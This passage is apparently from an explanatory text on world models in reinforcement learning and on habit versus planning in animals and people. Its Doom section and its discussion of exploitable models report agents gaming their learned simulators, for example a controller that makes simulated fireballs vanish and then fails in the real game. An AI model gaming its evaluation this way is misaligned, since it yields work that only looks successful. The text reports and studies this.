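A plan can rank highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. Suppose the robot has 100 corridors to choose from, all really worth 10, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking corridor will seem to be worth about 12.5, but the robot will get only 10. With 10,000 corridors, the highest estimate will be almost 13.9. Searching more options widens the gap between the chosen plan's estimated and actual value, even though the model's errors average out to zero across all the options.

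While it is planning, the robot can't tell an error in its model from a discovery. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional that players suspected its operator had made a mistake, but the move turned out to be brilliant. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include this story in *AI Finds A Way*, among 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, and argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. AlphaGo searched with the exact rules of Go, so its surprising move was at least possible. A planner with a learned model may find a surprising plan that appears to work only because the model allows something that can't happen.

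### How one-step errors grow

The *simulation lemma* limits how far a model's errors can distort the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's value in the real world, and V̂ is its value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step. ε_T is the largest error in the predicted next state, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. If a model puts 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong states, ε_T is 0.02, because that 1 per cent counts twice, once for the states that should have had it and once for the states that got it. The factor γ makes later rewards count less, as in Dreamer 4, and 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number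 of steps that matter.

Each error in the predicted reward affects only one step, so the total effect of these errors grows in proportion to the horizon. An error in the predicted state is worse because it puts the agent in the wrong place, and every later reward may then be wrong too. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the part of the limit due to state errors grows with the square of the horizon. The next table gives the limits for a model that predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step.

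| γ | Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Limit from the simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the simulation lemma gives an error bound of 9,990 for a value that can't exceed 1,000. The usual proof adds another 1 per cent error at every step, even after the errors add up to 100 per cent of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. After *t* steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which is 90 per cent after 10 steps and 37 per cent after 100.

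The limit can't be improved, because at least one case reaches it. In this case, the agent really stays in a rewarding state forever, but the model gives it a 1 per cent chance at each step of dropping into a state without rewards and never leaving.

When a planner uses the model to choose a policy, the loss can be twice the limit on the model's error for a single policy. This is because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one the planner chooses, each by up to that limit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement must come from changing what models learn to do, since better mathematics won't reduce the limit.

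An error in a value doesn't always change a decision. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable when one policy beats another in the model but loses to it in the real world, as the short corridor does. Its main theorem is that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can choose freely among policies, including those that mix actions at random. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where all policies score the same. This is because, unless the real and predicted scores rise together for every small change to every policy, some small change raises the predicted score and lowers the real one. The theorem still holds when the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

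The theorem also counts reversals too small to matter. If designers can tolerate reversals of up to ε, a planner is safe as long as its effective horizon is below √(ε/δ), where δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the limit is 10 steps. Doubling the limit requires a model with a quarter of the error. These results apply only to worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe.

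### Cheating at Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent, which trained entirely inside a world model, exploited that model's errors. In this version of the game, the player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. The model had learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die.

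In early experiments described in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models*, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The paper explains that the controller could search efficiently for flaws because it had access to the model's internal memory, like a player who can see inside the game's software.

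The model predicts several possible next states, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into picking one. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
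| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210, so the two controllers that were almost perfect inside the model did no better than chance in the real game.

Randomness helped partly by making the simulated monsters shoot. The model predicts a mixture of distinct possibilities, such as a monster shooting or staying put. At a temperature of 0.10, which allows little randomness, it kept predicting the possibility without fireballs, so the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. Higher temperatures also made the model harder to exploit, because a trick that depends on one exact series of predictions doesn't work reliably when the predictions vary. At 1.30 the simulated game became too difficult, and the controller learned a more cautious strategy with a lower average score but steadier results.

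The temperature that scored highest inside the model did worst in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber could not use the model's scores to choose the setting. They had to test in the real game to find that 1.15 worked best.

### When the most accurate model isn't the most useful

Designers usually train a world model to make accurate predictions and then use it to collect reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the conflict between these two aims *objective mismatch*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model with limited capacity that learns from images. Most of that capacity may go to predicting the background, which fills most of the picture, leaving too little for the small moving objects that the agent has to control.

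Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a pole balancing on a cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal. Models that were more accurate on expert runs tended to lead to more reward, but accuracy over the full range of situations had no clear relationship to reward.

The researchers also altered a model to lower the planner's score while keeping the model's predictions accurate. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. The planner's score at balancing the pole fell from 176 to 98, although the model's measured accuracy improved slightly. The planned actions were much the same as before except around step 25. Ordinary training may rarely produce a model like this, but nobody could have identified the faulty model from its accuracy.

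Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how the location of a model's errors affects planning, separately from their size. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six are relevant to the task, including the positions of the agent and the key. The other six are irrelevant, including the position of an object that moves at random. The researchers started with an exact model and added noise to its predictions. The planner succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the noise was only in the irrelevant numbers, as often as with the exact model. It succeeded 37 per cent of the time when the total error was almost the same but mostly in the relevant numbers.

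Which numbers matter depends on the goal. One of the six numbers that were irrelevant in the first task was a colour, and Wang and colleagues created a second task in which the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. Success dropped from 97 to 82 per cent with a model that was often wrong about the colour, but stayed at 97 per cent with a model that made errors of similar size in a number that was still irrelevant.

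A planner can fail completely when its model mispredicts an event that was rare in the training data. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, which almost never included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it predicted that an agent that had just picked up the key would probably not be carrying it. The door therefore never opened in the model, so the planner found no route to the goal and the agent never reached it.

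Error on the relevant numbers predicted the planner's success very well for the noisy models, but not for the seven models that learned from data. One of the learned models ignored the irrelevant numbers completely and had the smallest error of all on the relevant ones, yet the planner succeeded with it only 4 per cent of the time. Its rollouts drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

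A more radical approach is to stop asking the model for accurate predictions. Most planning methods repeat a one-step calculation called a *Bellman update*. Given a policy π and a value function v, it works out a new value for each state:

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as *value equivalent* if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A model that is value equivalent to the real world can leave out everything that doesn't affect those updates. Grimm argues that this principle explains the success of MuZero and other systems.

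A value-equivalent model can make false predictions. Suppose keys are available again and half of all requests succeed. A model could predict that asking for a key always leads to a certain room worth 7.5, although no such room exists. Asking would still be worth 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, and the robot would still correctly take the short corridor. But if a delivery became worth 18, the true value of asking would rise to 7 while the model's estimate would stay at 5.5, and the robot would wrongly switch to the long corridor. The model therefore works only for the goal it was built for, or goals close to it.

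A similar problem may affect behaviour as well as goals. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that found MuZero's model was accurate for the sequences it had trained on but poor for unfamiliar policies.

As a compromise, Lambert and colleagues trained the model on all kinds of situations but gave more weight to those near the best known run. This helped when data were scarce, but when the training data lay too close to the best run, the model became unreliable as soon as the agent strayed from that run. The method also requires knowing a good run in advance.

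### Testing a model by acting with it

The most direct test of a model's usefulness is to let an agent act with it and count the successes. This is called a *closed-loop test* because each action affects what the agent observes and has to predict next. *World Model for Robot Learning* describes such tests as stricter than judging separate predictions, since small errors can add up until the agent loses control.

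*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of closed-loop tests for models that generate images and video. At each step, a base policy proposes several plans, the world model generates what the agent would see under each plan, and a scoring procedure picks the best one. The next table shows results for a vision-language model used as the base policy, with and without the best world model for each task. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for the questions, which have their own score.

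| Task | No world model | Best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object that is partly hidden or at an odd angle | 50.3 | 64.8 |
| Finding the place shown in a picture | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| Answering questions about a building | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 44.5 | 46.5 |

World models helped most when the agent had to predict how a scene would look from another position. They hardly helped the robot arm, adding only four successes in 200 trials. None of the five video generators that Zhang and colleagues used without further training improved on the arm's base policy. Predicting what happens when a gripper touches an object is harder than predicting a change of view.

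Adding a world model helped a weaker base policy more. In the robot-arm trials, the weaker policy succeeded 24 per cent of the time on its own and 44.7 per cent with a world model, which is about what the vision-language model achieved without a world model.

Success depended more on whether the generated scene changed as the proposed action would change it than on how attractive the video looked. SVD, a video model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 61 per cent on the recognition task after extra training on recorded actions and their results. Wan2.1, which has 14 billion parameters, reached 58.3 per cent without that training.

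The agents also did better when they compared more futures. SVD's success rate on the recognition task rose from 53.4 to 61 per cent as the average number of predictions per episode rose from 3 to 11. The dangers of a wide search may not appear with so few options.

Researchers have kept finding the same gap in 2026. *WorldArena* (2026) compared general video generators with models designed for robots. The commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 produced the best-looking video, but improved little on the measures specific to robots. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes RoboWM-Bench, a test that extracts the actions from a generated video and checks whether they work when carried out. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that researchers who build generative world models have run into objective mismatch again without adopting the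 tools others had already developed for it.

A high success rate doesn't prove that the world model contributed anything, because the planner might have succeeded without it. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested this by replacing trained predictors with untrained ones in planners that used V-JEPA 2 and 2.1. With snow disturbing the images, a robot closed a door in 28 of 30 trials using the trained predictor and in none using the untrained one. In clear conditions, it opened a drawer in all 30 trials with the trained predictor and in none with the untrained one. But closing a door in clear conditions worked equally well with an untrained predictor. The robot could do it by always making the movement that brought its current view closer to the goal image.

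*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) finds that no existing benchmark was designed to test whether prediction helps a robot act. It proposes comparing each agent that uses a world model with a similar policy that acts without one.

### Can engineers design the model and the controller separately?

For one important class of systems, engineers can design the part that estimates the state and the part that chooses actions separately, and lose nothing by it. In these systems, the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), and the cost is quadratic:

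xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

yₜ = Cxₜ + vₜ

cost = E[ Σ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ) ]

Here x is the state, u the action, y the observation, and w and v are noise. Q and R set the penalties for being away from the target and for using effort. The *separation principle* states that the best possible controller has two parts. The first, a *Kalman filter*, calculates the best estimate x̂ₜ of the state from the observations so far. The second applies the rule

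uₜ = −Kx̂ₜ

as if the estimate were certainly correct. K depends on A, B, Q and R, but not on the noise. The filter's settings depend on A, C and the noise, but not on the costs.

Suppose the parcel robot has to stay in the middle of a corridor and estimates that it is 10 cm too far left. It should steer back by the same amount whether the estimate is accurate to 1 cm or to 5 cm. The engineers change only K if batteries become more expensive, and only the filter if they install a better sensor.

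The principle works because each action in such a system shifts the state by a known amount. The estimate is equally uncertain whatever the controller does, so the controller has no reason to choose an action just to gain information.

It also assumes that the equations are correct. In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle gave an example in which a controller of this kind was optimal for its model but could tolerate almost no error in it.

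The separation no longer holds when an agent doesn't know what its actions do. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied this problem around 1960 and called it *dual control*, because an action can both steer a system and reveal how it works. A small example shows why steering and learning conflict. A number x starts at 10, and the controller must bring it to 0. Each action u changes x by b × u, where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The controller has two actions and receives a penalty of x² after each.

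A controller that estimates b first and then acts as if the estimate were correct uses the average, 0. With b = 0 no action has any effect, so the controller does nothing, never learns b, and has a total cost of 100 + 100 = 200. A better controller first tries u = 1. This takes x to 11 or 9, for an average cost of (121 + 81)/2 = 101, slightly more than the 100 for doing nothing on that step. But the result reveals b, so the second action can take x exactly to 0, and the average total cost stays at 101. If the measurements were noisy, the first action would have to be large enough for its effect to stand out from the noise.

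In principle, an agent can find the right balance by treating its own uncertainty as part of the state and planning over what it will know later, as AIXI does. But there are so many possible beliefs that the exact calculation is feasible only for small problems.

Agents that learn their world models face a problem much closer to Feldbaum's than to the linear one, because the systems they control are rarely linear and their own policies determine which data the model learns from. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the aims of model learning and policy learning are neither fully aligned nor fully separable. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several related families of solutions.

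One solution is to train the model and the policy for the same objective. In *Mismatched No More*, by Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), a third network learns to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. The model learns to make predictions that this network classifies as real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the network can detect the predictions. Each update to the model or the policy raises the same lower bound on expected reward. The resulting agent was competitive with earlier model-based agents and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

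### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

A planner can avoid some errors if it can identify unreliable predictions. The usual method is to train an *ensemble*, a group of models that start from different random numbers or learn from different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little.

Suppose the parcel robot has seen only a handful of requests for a key, and five models put the chance of success at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.5, so a robot that plans with the average still takes the short corridor. A more cautious planner replaces each reward with

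r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u measures the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The five models value a request at −2, 1, 5.5, 10 and 13, which has a standard deviation of about 5.5. If the robot uses this as its penalty with λ = 1, the gate's value falls from 5.5 to roughly 0, and the robot takes the long corridor.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes two stricter methods. MOReL, an algorithm for learning from recorded data, treats every highly uncertain transition as leading to a dead end. Robust planning prepares for the worst case among a set of plausible models, which here means planning as though nobody ever hands out a key. Other systems stay close to familiar behaviour without measuring uncertainty. Dreamer 4 penalises departures from human play, and Caselli and colleagues benefited from restricting actions to familiar macro-actions.

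None of these methods would have helped the robot at the start of this section. Its data came from a time when half of all requests succeeded. Five models that learned from many such requests would all give a probability close to 0.5, so the penalty would be small and the robot would still go to the gate. An ensemble reveals gaps in the data but not errors that all its members share. Ha and Schmidhuber also thought that uncertainty estimates make it harder to exploit a model's errors but don't fully prevent it.

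### Curiosity and the noisy television

A cautious robot can also be wrong in a way it never discovers. Suppose half of all requests for a key succeed, but the robot's table puts their chance of success at zero. The robot takes the long corridor and doesn't ask for a key even when it meets the gate. It scores 10.25 per trip instead of 11.15, and because it never asks, it never gets evidence that the table is wrong. By contrast, a robot that is too optimistic about the key keeps going to the gate and being refused, so it soon has the evidence to correct its table.

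Some algorithms are therefore optimistic on purpose. R-Max assumes that anything the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward. In the parcel example, it would send the robot to the gate to ask for keys until it had a good estimate of how often requests succeed.

*Curiosity* rewards an agent for finding things that its model predicts badly. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested a simple version, which rewards the agent for increasing the same error that the model learns to reduce. The agent then looks for situations where its model fails, and the data it collects there can improve the model.

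An agent rewarded for encountering things it can't predict can get stuck watching a television that shows random static. It can never predict the next picture, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent had the opposite problem, since it preferred to give itself input that was easy to predict.

Suppose a television shows heads or tails at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25, so an agent rewarded for prediction error has a reason to keep watching. One way to get the agent to leave is to reward improvement in the model's predictions instead, because the model stops improving once it has learned that the two outcomes are equally likely. Another is to reward disagreement within an ensemble of models, which disappears after enough viewing because every model predicts 0.5.

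Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use signs of error both as a warning and as a source of curiosity. They trained a model like Dreamer 4's on 200 simulated tasks and studied rollouts that looked plausible but were false. For example, the model might show an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, or the ball in Pong might jump back into play after a point. These failures were most common where training data were sparse.

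Hansen and Wang predicted such failures with three signals, one of which is how much the model's predictions vary when it starts from different random numbers. At first, all three signals also rose in scenes with a lot of movement, whether or not the model was wrong, which is a mild form of the television problem. They corrected for this by dividing each signal by the amount of change in the scene.

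To collect new data, their agent imagines several series of actions, picks the one with the strongest signs of model error and carries it out in the environment. The researchers report that 50 such runs were enough to adapt the model to an environment it had never seen, and that this worked nearly as well as using data collected by people. All of this took place in simulators, where a crash does no damage. The designers of a real robot might encourage it to explore where its model is uncertain during supervised practice, then penalise uncertainty once it starts work.

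## How do animal and human brains divide the work?

The parcel robot's designers wrote its table, its goal and its planner separately, so they can change one part and see what happens. Experimenters can do something similar with a rat. They can change what it wants without teaching it anything new about its surroundings, or silence one region of its brain for an hour or so.

### Learning without a use for it

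In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions, once a day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end and made fewer wrong turns each day. Another group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found nothing for ten days and then found food on the eleventh. On day 12, these rats made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food from the start.

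The rats can't have learned 14 turns from a single meal, so they must have learned much of the layout before they had any use for it. Tolman called this *latent learning*. Some of his critics had a simpler explanation. Getting out of a maze is a small reward in itself, so the rats may have formed weak habits of turning the right way, and the food may only have made them more eager to act on those habits.

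Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) ran an experiment that is harder to explain by habit. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. Then they made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. In the test that followed, the lever produced no food, so the rats couldn't find out by pressing it that it led to something nasty. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they had worked for still pressed it less than the others. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, which pellet the lever produced and which pellet had made them ill.

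A rat that had stored only a value for pressing the lever would have kept pressing after the food was spoiled, and some rats do. In 1982, Adams reported that rats pressed less after the food was spoiled if they had made 100 rewarded presses in training, but not if they had made 500. The rats with more practice behaved like the robot with a stored policy, which kept taking the short corridor after the price of a key went up. It has been harder to produce the same change in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that tried to make people insensitive to the outcome by training them for longer, and all five failed.

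### A lever that rats suddenly wanted

The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment had felt ill after eating the pellets, so they had experienced the pellets' new value directly. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed an outcome's value without giving the rats any such experience.

Whenever a certain metal lever came out of the wall, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they showed the rats the levers without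 any solution.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and still ignored the third one. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, they lost much of their interest in the salt lever, again without tasting the strong solution in between.

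A learned value function would have stored a low number for the salt lever, and only new tastes of salt could have raised it. The rats seem instead to have stored what the lever predicts and used their current bodily state to work out how much they wanted the salt. This is like changing the robot's reward while keeping its table the same. Brain activity fits this account. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make when they have been very active. In part of the *nucleus accumbens*, a region involved in motivation, the lever and the salt deficiency together raised Fos much more than the deficiency did alone.

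The rats probably didn't have to learn that salt is good for a body that lacks it, since wild animals often run short of salt and evolution could have built in the rule. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments that also suggest this. In them, salt-deprived rats sought out a bitter or sour liquid that had once been mixed with salt. The lever-nibbling result also provides little evidence about planning, because nibbling a metal lever doesn't produce salt. The rats had a prediction and a goal but weren't comparing actions to find one that worked. When rats have to press a lever to earn a food, they often need to taste the food again in their new state before its new value affects how much they press.

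### Two strategies in one task

Psychologists wanted a test that could tell habit from planning on every choice, instead of once at the end of training. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the *two-step task*, which most psychologists now use for this purpose.

Each trial begins with a choice between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers another pair of symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. The 70 and 30 per cent never change, but the chances of a payout drift slowly, so players have to keep learning.

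Suppose a player picks A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A model-free player simply becomes more likely to pick A again, because A led to money. A model-based player reasons that the blue screen is better than it seemed, and that B is the usual way to get there. If both screens had seemed to be worth 0.5 and the win raises the blue one to 0.6, the new values are

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

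B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and the player should switch to B. The two strategies therefore predict different effects of one trial on the next:

| What happened last time | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | More likely to repeat the choice | More likely to repeat it |
| Unusual screen, win | More likely | Less likely |
| Usual screen, no win | Less likely | Less likely |
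| Unusual screen, no win | Less likely | More likely |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each. As a group, the players became more likely to repeat a choice after a win, but this effect also depended on whether they had reached the usual screen, so neither strategy explained the results by itself. The researchers then fitted a mixture of the two,

Q = wQ_MB + (1 − w)Q_MF

where Q_MB is an option's value according to the model-based strategy and Q_MF is its value according to the model-free one. The median weight on the model-based values, w, was 0.39.

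The players did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the *ventral striatum*, deep in the brain, reflected a mixture of model-based prediction errors and model-free ones, which are the differences between the reward a person got and the reward that habit had led them to expect. The model-based share was larger in people who planned more. Researchers had thought that this activity reflected only model-free errors, and Daw and colleagues took the result as evidence against a separate model-free learner in the brain.

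### Were the players confused?

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much of the apparent habit came from people misunderstanding the game. They reached this conclusion by accident, after some results in their study of habits fitted neither strategy. They then replaced the game's abstract symbols and percentages with a story about causes and effects in a physical system. According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an account of how the study came about, the new instructions removed all evidence of model-free learning.

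Simulations showed that a player who plans perfectly but has a wrong idea of the rules can make choices that look like a mixture of habit and planning. For example, someone who thinks the result depends on which side of the screen a symbol appears on may repeat a lucky choice for reasons that seem sensible to them. The mixture formula counts this as habit because it assumes the player's model is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too, since an observer can't work out how someone plans without making assumptions about what they believe.

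People may also have had little reason to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning barely increases a player's winnings in the original version of the task. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) reports direct evidence that people can have a model without using it. The path of the computer mouse as people made their choices showed that they had learned how a task worked, even when their choices gave no sign of it.

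The 39 per cent that Daw and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how much people plan in general. People's choices in the task are still good evidence that they can use a model of how one situation leads to another, because a pure habit learner would ignore whether a choice had led to its usual screen.

### Choosing between habit and planning

If the brain can use both methods, it needs a way to select which one controls the next action. In 2005, Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate. Early in training, a model makes better use of a few experiences. After long practice, the stored values are reliable, while small errors still accumulate over a long simulation. This would explain why Adams's rats stopped responding to the value of the food after 500 presses.

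Other researchers think that the brain weighs the extra reward from planning against the effort it takes. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust their strategy to their surroundings, and report that the demands of the environment guide whether they plan. But it isn't clear that planning takes more effort. In experiments with clearer instructions, people made more model-based choices and showed less mental effort, the opposite of what the theory predicts. For someone who understands how a game works, following its logic may be easier than keeping track of which symbol has led to rewards.

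A brain can also compromise by storing predictions of where each action leads instead of how good the action is. Computer scientists call this a *successor representation*. In the parcel example, the robot could store the fact that the short corridor leads to the office on 85 per cent of trips and past the locked gate on 30 per cent, and that the corridor itself uses 1 unit of battery. When a parcel is worth 15, the corridor scores 0.85 × 15 − 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 11.15, and when it is worth 40, the same stored numbers give 32.4. But if the staff stop handing out keys, the 85 per cent is wrong until the robot learns a new figure. In two experiments, people also adjusted more easily to changed rewards than to changed routes.

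Recordings from single neurons also suggest that, although brain areas do different jobs, they don't divide neatly into one region for habits and another for plans. Miranda, Butler and colleagues recorded from monkeys doing a version of the two-step task (*Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*). Neurons in the *anterior cingulate cortex*, near the front of the brain, carried the combination of reward, transition and choice that a model-based player needs. Neurons in the caudate, part of the striatum, also carried model-based values, but the striatum had signals resembling model-free prediction errors too.

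### Silencing the hippocampus

Brain recordings can't show whether an area is necessary for planning, because an area may be active during planning without contributing to it. In *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) tested whether areas were necessary by silencing parts of rats' brains with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing. They were most interested in the *hippocampus*, which stores memories of events and contains *place cells*, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

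The rats learned a version of the two-step task with water as the reward. A rat first pokes its nose into one of two ports. One choice opens the left outcome port 80 per cent of the time and the right outcome port 20 per cent, and the other choice does the reverse. At any moment, one outcome port gives water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these chances swap without warning. To do well, the rat has to keep track of which outcome port is better and make the choice that usually opens it.

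The rats planned almost all the time. When Miller and colleagues silenced either the upper part of the hippocampus or the *orbitofrontal cortex*, an area above the eyes, the rats relied less on planning. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that the researchers suggested the rats showed so little habit because they had much more training than human players get. More training had the opposite effect on Adams's rats. The difference is probably that the good port kept changing for Miller's rats, so no fixed habit could work for long.

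A part of the brain can also help an animal plan without itself choosing the animal's actions. A later experiment with the same task, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, used the fact that the rats choose between the first two ports but learn about the outcome ports, where they have no choice. It found that the values in the orbitofrontal cortex help the rat learn from its reward but don't directly drive its next choice. In terms of LeCun's design, these values help train the critic rather than score the actor's proposals.

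People with hippocampal damage have also done the two-step task. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* discusses such patients to support its proposal that the hippocampus learns how states lead to one another and part of the striatum learns which responses to make.

However, rats can find new routes without a working hippocampus, at least in some conditions. In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, rats had to return to a fixed home location from changing starting points. An earlier study had found that place cells seem to trace out the path home just before a rat sets off, which suggested that rats use these cells to plan the route. But silencing the upper hippocampus in 28 trained rats hardly lengthened their paths home. After eight training sessions, the rats may have been able to find home using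 the landmarks around it. Miller's rats, by contrast, had to work out repeatedly which action led to the better port, without any landmark to indicate it.

### People who know what to do and don't do it

A person can understand a situation and still fail to act on it. In 1996, John Duncan and colleagues asked people to watch pairs of letters and digits appear side by side and read out only the letters on one side. Towards the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side, and a minus sign meant they should watch the left. Some people ignored the sign, although they could explain afterwards what it meant.

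Duncan called this *goal neglect*. It was common in people with frontal lobe damage and in healthy people with low scores on tests of abstract reasoning, and rare in people with above-average scores. In 2008, his group found that people were more likely to neglect a rule when the instructions contained more rules, even if the extra ones didn't apply to the current trial. So a person who remembers a rule still needs some process to make it guide their behaviour at the right moment, much as LeCun's configurator is supposed to set up the other modules. That process seems to have limited capacity.

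Laboratory tests are short, and an experimenter usually tells people when to start each part. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) described three people with head injuries affecting the frontal lobes who did well on intelligence tests but had great trouble organising their lives. The researchers sent them to a shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a loaf of brown bread, finding out some prices and being at a certain place at a certain time. They also had to follow rules, such as not going into a shop without buying something. The patients worked inefficiently and broke far more rules than healthy people did. They had no trouble with any single errand, but they struggled to keep several aims in mind and switch between them without prompting.

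The best-known experiment on knowing what to do without doing it is the *Iowa gambling task*. In the version by Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997), players draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card from two decks wins $100, but occasional penalties are so large that ten cards lose $250 on average. Every card from the other two decks wins only $50, but the penalties are smaller, so ten cards gain $250 on average. The researchers measured how much the players sweated and paused the game every so often to ask what they thought was going on.

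Before healthy players could say which decks were bad, they began to sweat when about to reach for one and began to avoid them. Three of the ten never worked out how the decks differed but still chose well. Six patients with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, didn't sweat in anticipation. They kept choosing the bad decks, even though three of them had worked out which ones were bad. Bechara and colleagues concluded that emotional signals from the body guide decisions before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without these signals may not be enough to choose well.

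Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with 20 healthy players and asked much more precise questions, such as how much they expected to win or lose from each deck. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and often knew before their choices showed it. Bechara's broad questions had probably missed this knowledge, so the results from healthy players don't show that the body reacts to the difference between decks before the player is aware of it.

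Maia and McClelland, who didn't test patients themselves, pointed out another explanation for the patients' choices. The bad decks start with a run of large wins, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by moving some of the losses to the start of the decks, and patients with the same kind of damage then did as well as healthy people. Most of the patients' difficulty therefore seems to have been in revising a first impression. This explanation fits less well with the three patients who could name the bad decks and chose them anyway, though three is a small sample.

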